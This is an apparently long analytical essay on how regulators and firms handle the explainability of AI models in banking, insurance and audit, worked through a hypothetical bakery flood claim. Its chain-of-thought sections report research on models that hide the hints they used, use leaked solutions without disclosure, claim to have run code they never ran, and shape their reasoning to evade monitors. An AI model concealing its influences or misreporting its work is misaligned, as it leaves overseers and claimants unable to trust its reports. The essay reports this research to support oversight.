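
OSFI also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating safeguards, such as capital set aside against losses, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. Read literally, this rule could allow approval with a good enough justification and no safeguards.

Models bought from vendors are a particular problem because the vendor may refuse to disclose how they work. Half the UK firms in a 2024 survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues said they only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on third-party models. When institutions asked OSFI about vendors' black-box models and vendors who won't share documentation, it replied that each institution remains responsible for getting what it needs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and says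 a firm that doesn't fully understand a third-party model must not consider it fit for purpose. This is the closest any of these rules comes to setting a minimum level of understanding, and it would seem to rule out every commercial language model, since not even the developers fully understand them.

Singapore has taken the opposite approach to the United States on scope. Its monetary authority issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls take effect a year later.

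### Most explanation from the least explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues chart the common principle behind these rules, showing how the explanation a supervisor might require depends on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. The chart is stylised and shows only relative levels, so a bank can't use it to judge whether a particular explanation is good enough.

They also point out that the principle requires the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Suppose a bank could use either a scorecard or a neural network for the same mortgages. The two are equally material, but the network gets a higher risk rating because it is more complex. The bank must then document the network's logic more fully and have validators examine it more often.

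Requiring extra work for an opaque model seems reasonable for mortgages, because a bank that doesn't want to do it can use a scorecard instead. The requirement is more troublesome when no simpler model can do the job. A scorecard can't summarise a 60-page credit file, so the bank has to choose between a tool it can't explain and having someone read the file.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors start by requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it even though it doesn't fully meet the explainability standard. No lender would qualify for this exception on the FICO loan data, where readable models did as well as complex ones.

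A bank with such a waiver would have to accept safeguards. They could include:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- continuous monitoring of its outputs;
- stricter data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions;
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a relevant flaw appears.

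Under the proposal, waivers would be available only where the "explainability gap is limited". Supervisors can measure whether one model predicts defaults better than another, but there is no accepted way to measure how far a model falls short of being explainable. Large language models presumably fall far short, so the waiver would not help the banks that need it most. According to the paper, firms may have to confine such models to low-risk activities.

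Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a different compromise for models that calculate a bank's capital requirement. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, already has an output floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard formulas.

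Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are £10 billion under the formulas and £6 billion under its opaque model. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need £800 million of capital under the formulas and £480 million under the model. The 72.5% floor raises the model's figure to £580 million, and a stricter floor of, say, 85% would raise it to £680 million. With the stricter floor, the bank would still gain something from having a better model. Supervisors would also know, without an explanation of the model, that the requirement couldn't fall more than £120 million below the formulas' result, however wrong the model was.

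Insurance supervisors have set out a wider range of options. In a July 2025 paper on AI, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors said that supervisors should require insurers to meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems, especially outcomes that materially affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could do this by using only simple, explainable systems, or by using a complex system to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model without replacing it. In the second case, the traditional model still sets the premium, so the insurer can explain the price, and actuaries use the complex system to see where the traditional model might be wrong.

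The association suggests that insurers consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools are inadequate. If a highly complex system can't be explained as well as desired, the association wants insurers to consider compensating controls, such as guardrails and human oversight, and to document them. Both suggestions could apply to a system that refuses expensive health claims, and the summary doesn't make clear which comes first. The simpler model seems the safer choice where one exists, because the association singles out claims decisions as especially in need of explanation.

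### One bank, four models

The table gives the likely treatment of four models at a hypothetical bank that operates in all three countries, has assets well above $30 billion, and has permission to use its own capital models in the UK. The four are a model that ranks which products to advertise to each customer, a retail credit score, a capital model for loans to large companies, and a language model that summarises credit files for loan officers.

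| Model | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing ranker | Probably immaterial | In scope, probably low | Possibly negligible and exempt |
| Retail credit score | Material | Material, and more complex if opaque | Probably high, partly because of its effect on customers |
| Capital model | Material through both purpose and exposure | Material, with separate rules for approval | High |
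| Credit-file summariser | Outside the guidance | In scope, often rated high | In scope, rated according to its use |

The US bank needs little more than a record of the marketing ranker and a check on its performance. The UK authority defined "model" broadly enough to include systems that recommend products, so the ranker belongs in the UK inventory. If it covers five million customers, it is large by one of the authority's measures, but a bad recommendation costs the bank almost nothing, so a general description of what drives the ranking should be enough. How much explanation is needed is less clear if the ranker also decides who sees an offer of a cheap loan, because people who never see the offer may pay more elsewhere. Only the Canadian rules expressly count such effects on customers when setting the explanation required.

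The credit score needs a thorough global explanation in all three countries. Validators should know which inputs matter, how changes in them affect the score and whether the score predicts defaults. In the US, validators can partly rely on a comparison with another model. None of the three sets of rules specifies what the bank must tell a refused applicant, so the bank could satisfy its validators and still send an inadequate refusal letter.

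When the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking standards, first planned to let banks use their own models to calculate capital, it warned that a black box that staff don't understand well gives no confidence in the results. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. The capital rules require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model can produce an unintuitive estimate that is more accurate. The rules don't specify whether a bank may keep such an estimate.

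In the UK, poor explainability under SS1/23 would not in itself block approval of the capital model, because approval depends on separate capital rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) confirm that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for approval.

The three countries differ most on the summariser. The US guidance doesn't cover it, but the UK's does because its definition of a model includes qualitative output. Canadian institutions asked OSFI whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI granted no general exemption and told them to rate each model by how they use it. It also said that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm.

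How the bank uses the summariser is not easy to establish. An omission does little harm if loan officers read the whole file and use the summary to find their way around it, but it can decide the loan if they read only the summary. Suppose the bank processes 20,000 files a year, 1,000 of them contain a serious past default, and the summariser leaves out 2% of those defaults. Twenty borrowers a year would then look safer than they are. If the bank rated the tool as a minor convenience when it bought it, that rating would become wrong as officers grew to trust the summaries and stopped opening the files.

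No supervisor says what a sufficient explanation of a summary would be. A list of influential words would not help the loan officer much. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source page would be more useful, because the officer could check it. But the links can't show what the summary left out. To measure that, the bank could insert known defaults into several hundred test files and count how many appear in the summaries. This test would not explain the summary, but it may be the best evidence available.

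### Can monitoring and limits replace explanation?

Many banks would like supervisors to accept such evidence more widely. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables argued that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs is no longer workable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results. Members of the industry panel also asked supervisors to consider mitigating factors when rating generative AI, and one doubted whether complexity alone should determine the rating.

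There is a strong case for judging a model by its results rather than by whether it can be explained. An explanation that ranks the 35th most important variable second may be worse than none, because it gives a validator false confidence. A comparison of predicted with actual defaults is much harder to dispute. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. A bank that insists on understanding its models might also reject one that would have identified risky loans earlier, making the bank less safe.

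In a drug trial, researchers decide at random who gets the drug, whereas a lender gives loans only to applicants its model approves. Suppose a credit model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and predicts that 210 of them will default. If 210 do, the monitoring report will show that the prediction was right, but not how many of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could estimate this by lending to a random 500 of them. If the loans are £3,000 each, a fifth of the borrowers default and the bank recovers nothing from them, it would lose £300,000, less the interest the other borrowers pay.

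For some loans, monitoring also takes far too long to detect an error in the model. Suppose the capital model puts the risk of default for each of 500 large companies at 0.1% a year, when it is really 0.2%. Over five years, the bank should expect 2.5 defaults if the model is right and five if it is wrong. But even if the model is right, the chance of five or more is about 11%, assuming defaults are independent. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so five years with few defaults is even weaker evidence that the model is right. The bank could therefore hold far too little capital against these loans for years before it detected the problem.

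An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault in a model before any loan fails. For example, a credit model might be trained on data from a period when lenders let struggling customers pause their payments. Few of those customers fell into arrears, so their records look healthy. A validator who knows that the model relies heavily on recent arrears can see that it will misjudge these customers once the pauses end. Monitoring the default rate alone would reveal the problem only months later.

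The Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that checking an AI model every six months may be too infrequent if the model keeps recalibrating itself, and that performance may collapse too abruptly for the bank to repair the model in time. It wants banks to consider having a fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. A bank can switch off the credit score and return to its old scorecard the same day, but it can switch off the summariser only if it still employs enough people to read the files.

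Human oversight, which both Pérez-Cruz and colleagues and the insurance supervisors list as a compensating control, is a poor substitute for explanation. An employee who doesn't know why a model refused an applicant has little basis for overruling it. She may catch an absurd result, but most wrong decisions don't look absurd. Oversight works better for the summariser, because the loan officer can compare the summary with the file.

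Banks could resolve part of the dispute if they stopped equating explanation with attribution charts. A validator who tests a model by rerunning it with higher incomes, later arrears or a simulated recession also learns how it responds to its inputs. This is the most reliable part of what she could learn from an explanation, and the method works even on models that nobody can interpret. Supervisors could accept the results of such tests in place of a description of the model's inner workings without lowering their standards.

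Limits on use are a good substitute for explanation when the harm falls on the bank and it is clear which direction is safe. A capital floor works because holding too much capital is much less dangerous than holding too little. A credit score has no equivalent safe direction, since approving too many people leads to losses for the bank and debts that borrowers can't repay, while refusing too many denies loans to people who would have repaid them. Limiting the number of refusals would not help an applicant who was wrongly scored. A banking supervisor also could not waive the lender's duty to give that applicant the principal reasons for a refusal under Regulation B or, under the GDPR, an account of the procedure it actually applied.

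## An insurance claim refused on a language model's advice

Business interruption insurance replaces the income a firm loses when damage or some other insured event stops it trading. In a hypothetical case study from the Actuaries Institute, an AI system interprets such a policy and recommends declining a claim. A claims assessor sees the recommendation, the clauses it cites and some past cases, then has to accept or override the recommendation. The institute doesn't specify the technology, but a language model is the obvious tool for reading a policy, so this section assumes the insurer uses one.

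The institute suggests that a marketing model may need relatively little explanation, a pricing model substantially more, and an automatic refusal of service still more. High average accuracy doesn't remove the need for explanation. If a system recommends declining 5,000 claims and is right in 98% of cases, it is still wrong in 100, and some of those claimants may become insolvent.

Suppose a bakery closes for six weeks after water comes in during a storm. Its policy covers storm damage but excludes flood, which it defines as water that escapes from a river or creek onto normally dry land. A nearby creek burst its banks at 1 p.m., and water entered the shop at 3 p.m. The loss adjuster, the specialist who inspected the damage, also wrote in the file that it "looks like flood". The model recommends declining the claim and gives the timing as its reason.

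The owner wants to know whether the policy excludes her loss. That depends on the contract and on where the water came from, whether or not the insurer used a model. What caused the model to recommend a decline is a separate question. The model may have followed only the adjuster's opinion, in which case the timing might help to justify the decline but did not cause the recommendation.

The reason for a decision is harder to separate from its cause in credit scoring than in insurance claims. A lender has usually promised the applicant nothing, so the score itself is the reason for refusing her. An insurer has already promised to pay in defined circumstances, so anyone with the policy and the facts can check its decision against that promise.

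### A share for every word

The closest equivalent to a lender's list of factors is an attribution over words, which scores each word in the file by its effect on the output. In the simplest version, a program deletes one word at a time, reruns the model and records how far the probability of "decline" falls. Other versions use gradients, or Shapley values with the words as players. For a long file, the program can treat whole sentences as single inputs. Someone also has to choose which part of the output to explain. The word "decline" is convenient, but the claimant will mostly read the paragraphs that follow it.

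Suppose the policy reads "We do not cover loss caused by flood." If the program deletes "not", the policy covers flood and the recommendation probably reverses, so "not" receives one of the largest shares. That result is accurate, but it doesn't help the bakery understand why its claim was refused. A reason for declining has to connect a clause to a fact, for example that the policy excludes creek water and the water came from the creek. Separate shares for "creek", "flood" and "1 p.m." don't show that connection, and they could look much the same if the model had compared the two times the wrong way round.

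Deleting one document at a time can also miss the effect of repeated evidence. If the adjuster's note and the owner's email both call the water a flood, deleting only one may change nothing. Each then gets a share of zero, even if together they determined the recommendation. The same problem arose for a loan applicant with two bad factors when either one was enough to trigger a penalty.

Some tools instead colour the words by attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of a text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often change these weights drastically without changing the prediction, though their models were much smaller than today's.

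Attribution over sentences helps a reviewer decide what to test. If the adjuster's note has a larger share of the attribution than the record of the creek's level, she can remove the note and run the claim again. An insurer can do this even with a closed model, available only through the developer's servers, as long as it can see the output probabilities or estimate them from repeated runs. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights.

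### The reasoning the model writes

A chain of thought looks much more like an explanation, but the model may have written it to support a conclusion already taken from the adjuster's note. For the bakery, it might quote the definition of flood, compare the two times and conclude that creek water entered the shop. The assessor can check every step, but this won't show whether the model relied on those steps to reach its conclusion.

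Researchers look for this by planting hints. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 either worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A or questions that suggested an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

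Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic's researchers tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. They asked it again with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a particular answer.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch.
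4. They counted how many of those chains of thought mentioned the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rate as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning chains that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an assessor shouldn't take detailed reasoning as a sign of candour.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the kind of hint. Most of the hints have a rough equivalent in a claim file:

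| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Similar item in a claim file |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | An earlier automated recommendation on the same claim |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | The loss adjuster's opinion |
| Hidden tags give an answer key | 69.9% | A status code such as "declined" |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | An instruction about the insurer's target for declines |
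| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | Perhaps a leaked legal opinion |

The figure for the professor comes from another language model, used as a strict judge, that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A looser count, which accepted almost any mention of the professor, gave 97.3%. So the reasoning usually mentioned the professor's opinion but often presented the answer as independently derived. Similarly, a chain of thought that mentions the adjuster's note may still understate how much the note mattered.

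DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young thinks the likely causes are more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Because the rates depend so much on the set-up, an insurer can't assume that any of them would hold for its own policies.

The insurer should at least keep both the model's reasoning and its final answer. By a keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression. That reading seems too strong, because the models had instructions to pick one option and a short answer naturally leaves out the working.

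Newer models can also omit the source of an answer when they report to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model the company released in September, describes a test using coding tasks whose files already contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without disclosing it in its final message 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the test did not measure what the model's reasoning contained.

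Keeping the full reasoning may be impossible with a closed model, because developers often show customers only a summary. One motive for withholding the full text is that competitors could train their own models on it, as Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out. They describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

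- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing makes possible, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove steps and check whether the answer changes as it should.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning, and check whether the model then does worse.

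An insurer can plant hints in test claims without anyone's permission. Altering the model's reasoning partway through is harder, because Anthropic, for example, doesn't let commercial users insert text into its models' thinking. The insurer therefore depends partly on the developers' own tests. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three leading developers reports a full set of these tests.

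Anthropic's score for "unfaithful thinking" measures whether a model's thinking would surprise someone who had seen only the final output. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. A model could do well on this measure even if its thinking and its output both left out the adjuster's note.

### When the reasoning is informative

The hint experiments look for failures, so they can't show how much a typical explanation is worth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by testing whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do. They gave a model a short profile, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar profile in which one or two facts were different. They predicted once without the explanation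 and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%.

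Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4.5 family, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion also held when the researchers used the chain of thought instead of the explanation. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain some information that an outside observer can't work out from the answer.

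Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, leading all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The equivalent risk for an insurer is a model that justifies refusing the bakery's claim with a strict reading of "flood" but doesn't apply that reading to the restaurant next door.

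A model's written reasoning tends to be more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written steps, unless they had considerable help. By this logic, the assessor could put more trust in a long calculation of the bakery's lost income, minus wages saved and subject to several limits, than in two sentences about why the water counts as flood.

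But this protection weakens as models improve. Davies and Bearman note OpenAI's report that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. These tests mostly concern misbehaviour, not insurance claims, but they suggest that an insurer shouldn't trust a new version's reasoning just because it trusted the previous version's.

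An insurer buying a model because of its "faithfulness" score should ask what the score measures. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses Mayne and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. It treats monitorability as a separate property, defined as whether someone reading only the reasoning can detect an influence that changed the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on others.

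### Tracing the computation

If the model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the computation directly. Anthropic's researchers published a method for this in 2025, which produces an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", only a few of which are active at any time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to Texas, and another to sums ending in 5.
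2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Where the imitation falls short, they add an error term so that the result matches the model's.
3. They hold the model's attention fixed. Each feature's direct effect on later ones is then a simple multiplication, so they can calculate how much it contributed.
4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features until the diagram is small enough to read.
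5. They suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method justifies the answer, but the model did not use it.

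Another of their examples is closer to the bakery's claim. They asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose an intermediate value that would produce it. A model given "looks like flood" could similarly select the facts that support that conclusion.

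The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and a claim file may run to thousands of words. The method also holds attention fixed, which is a serious limitation for this use. Attention helps the model connect a clause on page 12 with a time in a weather report, and the graph doesn't explain why it did so.

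Tools have improved since. In May 2025 Anthropic released software that lets outsiders build such graphs for open-weight models. For its September 2026 model, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words the model's internal activity at one point in the text. In one session, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. The autoencoder's description at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it wrote its reasoning about whether to take it.

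This would help an insurer find out whether the model had settled on "decline" before it considered the timing. But the description is generated text and can be wrong. Anthropic also applied the method mainly to sessions that its monitoring had already flagged, so the examples don't show how often it would succeed on ordinary work.

Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which an insurer using a closed model doesn't have. The developer could trace how the model handled a disputed claim, if it agreed to and privacy law allowed the insurer to share the file. The insurer could also switch to an open-weight model, probably a less capable one, and run the tools itself. In either case, it would learn at most what caused the recommendation, and would still need to interpret the policy to decide whether it excludes the bakery's loss.

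### A justification that doesn't depend on the model

The insurer can ask the model to draft a justification that someone else can check. Nobody then has to believe that the draft describes how the model reached its recommendation.

The draft starts with an exact quotation of the clause. An ordinary program can confirm that the words appear in the version of the policy in force on the day of the storm, which catches invented clauses. Next, it breaks the exclusion into its conditions and matches each one to a document in the file. The assessor then reads the documents and makes her own decision. For the bakery, her notes might look like this:

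| What the exclusion requires | Evidence | Assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Water covered land that is normally dry | Photographs of the street and shop | Established |
| The water had escaped from a river or creek | Creek overflowed at 1 p.m.; adjuster's note, which gives no reasons | Not established, because the street drains had also overflowed |
| That water caused the closure | Repair invoices and dates | Established, if the second condition is |

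This shows the weak point in the insurer's case. The timing fits creek water, but it also fits rain that the drains couldn't carry away. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the assessor should find out where the water came from, perhaps by asking a hydrologist, before she declines the claim. She didn't need to know how the model works internally to see this weakness.

A quotation check, like the source links in a credit-file summary, can't show what the draft left out, such as the overflowing drains. So the assessor must read the file herself, or at least search it for evidence against the recommendation. The insurer can make this easier by also having the model draft the strongest argument for paying the claim.

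The Actuaries Institute warns that a recommendation supported by cited clauses looks authoritative and is hard to override, particularly under time pressure. The citations let the assessor check the justification, but they may therefore also discourage her from doing so. It would help to show her the clause and the documents first, and the recommendation only after she has noted a provisional view. She also needs enough time and the authority to disagree.

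A justification can pass all these checks and still be wrong in law. In the first Australian test case on COVID-19 business interruption claims, insurers relied on an exclusion for diseases declared under the Quarantine Act 1908 "and subsequent amendments". Parliament had repealed that Act in 2016 and replaced it with the Biosecurity Act, under which the government listed COVID-19. The insurers argued that the exclusion extended to the new Act, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected this in November 2020. Experienced professionals had disagreed about the wording, and the institute thinks a system trained on pre-pandemic decisions would probably have been systematically wrong. With an exact quotation, the claimant's lawyer can at least see which words to dispute.

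According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the international insurance supervisors' guidance for unfamiliar losses like these is that a system should fail safely or pass the case to a person when it can't provide enough confidence. But the model may not recognise that a loss is unfamiliar, so an insurer could list events that always go to a specialist, such as a new disease or a change in the law since it wrote the policy.

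### Running the claim again

A sound justification for refusing one claim doesn't show whether the insurer treats similar claims alike. A long policy gives an insurer many grounds for refusal, and a model might find them more readily for some customers than for others. The insurer has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether this happens.

The insurer can begin by running the same file several times. If the model recommends declining in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Ten matching runs would not rule this out, because all ten would recommend declining about 35% of the time. Making the model always choose the most likely word would hide the disagreement, but the case would be just as close. The insurer could then vary the wording or the order of the documents to see whether the recommendation changes.

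Next, it can change one fact at a time. Here are invented results for the bakery, with 50 runs of each version:

| Version of the file | Runs recommending "decline" |
|---|---|
| Original | 45 |
| Creek overflows at 6 p.m., after the water entered | 40 |
| Adjuster's note removed | 15 |
| Both changes | 2 |
| Different owner's name and suburb | 44 |

The model gave the timing as its reason. When the creek overflows three hours after water entered the shop, the model still recommends declining in 40 runs, and the difference of five runs could easily be chance. Removing the note has a much larger effect. Without the note, the same change in timing lowers the count from 15 to 2, so timing does seem to matter in that case. The stated reason is therefore incomplete, and the note can outweigh facts that contradict it.

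The model may still have been right to consider the note, because the adjuster saw the damage and a sensible assessor would give that some weight too. But the note contains no evidence about where the water came from. The insurer should therefore ask the adjuster for reasons and consider withholding such opinions from the model until the model has assessed the facts.

The last row is mildly reassuring about bias from the owner's name and suburb, but one claim is not enough to rule it out, so the insurer would need to repeat the comparison across many claims. Some changed files will also be unrealistic. For example, if the overflow time is changed but the weather report still refers to flooding at 2 p.m., the file contradicts itself, and the test may measure how the model handles contradictions.

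Such tests also show the limit of what any explanation can achieve. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* notes that a model's consistency limits how well anyone can predict it. If a model recommends declining in 70% of runs on an unchanged file, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than 70% of the time, even with a perfect explanation.

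The insurer should record the model version and repeat its tests whenever the version changes. The Actuaries Institute points out that vendors may update a model without telling customers, which undermines earlier validation. Running a fixed set of test claims every week could reveal such an update.

### What the claimant, the manager and the supervisor should receive

The bakery's owner should get the checkable justification, with the clause and the facts that the insurer relied on, and the name of someone who can reconsider the decision. Attribution scores would not help her challenge the refusal, and a chain of thought might lead her to argue with reasoning that had no effect on it. The insurer should still tell her that it used AI, partly because she may suspect that the assessor merely approved the recommendation. If the assessor did, or if she alleges discrimination, the cause of the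 recommendation also matters, and she is entitled to doubt a justification written afterwards.

The claims manager is responsible for all the recommendations, so behavioural tests are the most useful to her. Sentence attributions and chains of thought can help her choose which facts to change in those tests. She also needs to know whether assessors exercise their own judgement. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 declines and assessors override 10 of them. Of the 990 claimants who are refused, 200 complain, and the insurer or the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which resolves such disputes, reverses 60 of the decisions. Even if all ten overrides were right, assessors caught only ten of at least 70 bad recommendations. Some of the 790 claimants who did not complain may also have been wrongly refused.

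The supervisor should ask for the test results, the override and reversal rates and a sample of complete claim files. It can then rerun some of the tests or check the justifications against the policies. The file can include a chain of thought, as long as the insurer doesn't present it as proof of how the model reached its recommendation. Attribution graphs would be informative if a developer could supply them, but at present a supervisor that insisted on them would in effect prohibit closed models.

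The Actuaries Institute also wants the insurer to be able to trace responsibility among its assessor, claims manager and data science team when a decline is overturned. For that, the insurer needs separate records of the justification and the tests. If a hydrologist later finds that the bakery's water came from the drains, the assessor's notes will show whether she examined the evidence about the creek. The test records will show whether the data science team knew how strongly the model followed adjusters' opinions, and whether anyone told the manager.

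## Audit tools: explaining a method or having confidence in its output

An auditor can often check an AI tool's output against a company's documents. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has twice published guidance on what auditors should know about the tool beyond its output. In June 2025 it asked audit firms to document how their AI tools can be explained. Its March 2026 guidance on language models and agents is mainly about whether firms can have "appropriate confidence" in the output.

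### A tool that flags unusual journal entries

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's books. A manager who wants to inflate profits can post a false one, so auditors search for suspicious entries, usually with fixed rules that pick out certain posting times or amounts. In the FRC's 2025 example, a fictional audit firm builds a tool that also looks for subtler patterns in a retailer's books. The firm's teams must use it if the data are good enough and other work hasn't already reduced the risk of fraud to an acceptably low level.

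The firm considers two models. One uses statistical techniques to find entries that differ from the rest of the ledger, and needs no training. The other is a neural network that learns the retailer's usual patterns from current and past entries, then flags entries that don't fit those patterns. Auditors must be able to see why either model flagged an entry, so the firm adds techniques such as SHAP and LIME to the neural network.

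If someone posts entries to the wrong account all year, those entries won't look unusual. The firm therefore adds fixed rules for suspicious combinations of accounts. It weights each rule and the model's score, and sets a threshold above which the team must investigate.

Suppose the tool flags ten entries labelled "customer refund" because each is for about £8,000, while hundreds of others with that label are for about £40. The auditor checks the ten and finds that the amounts are correct. The £40 entries may then be the ones that aren't refunds. Something similar happens in the FRC's example, where the team finds that the unflagged entries have the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine. A team that saw only a list of flags would probably have had no reason to look at those entries.

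A wrong explanation can also misdirect the auditor's work. If the tool flagged an entry because of who posted it, but the SHAP chart attributed the flag to the amount, the auditor might match the amount to an invoice and close the case. The FRC asks firms to test their tools, but doesn't specifically ask them to test whether the explanations are faithful.

### What the firm writes down

The 2025 guidance divides the records between a central file, which covers the tool in general, and the file for each audit.

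| Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and what it is for | A brief description, the version, and any settings, data or prompts the team used |
| When it is appropriate to use the tool | Why the team thought it appropriate here, and how it ensured that the data were complete and accurate |
| How the firm developed and tested the tool | Evidence that the firm approved it for this audit |
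| How the tool is appropriately explainable | How the team used the output to reach a judgement or plan more work |

The level of explainability and the amount of documentation can both vary with the tool's intended use. If an auditor uses a language model to research a client's business and checks everything it produces against the cited sources, the FRC thinks the firm may reasonably document less about the model. A chatbot that answers staff questions about the firm's methods may not need to appear on the audit file.

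When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets the team decide whether to document every run or only the last. This seems too lenient. If the first run flags 80 entries and the last, with different settings, flags 20, a reviewer who sees only the last run can't tell whether the team improved the settings or just reduced its workload.

Firms that buy their tools may not be able to get all this information. The FRC lets them rely on independent assurance that a tool works, and judge its explainability from whatever the vendor discloses. This probably affects a lot of tools, since most AI now used in audit comes as a feature added to an existing product, as Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the accountants' institute ICAEW, says in its article *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). Clark wanted the 2026 guidance to include ideas for working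 with vendors. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, complained that the guidance often assumes firms have in-house specialists, which small firms don't.

### Why materiality works differently in an audit

An auditor gives an opinion on a whole set of accounts and must have sufficient appropriate evidence for it, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. How much the auditor needs to know about a tool therefore depends on how much of that evidence the tool provides.

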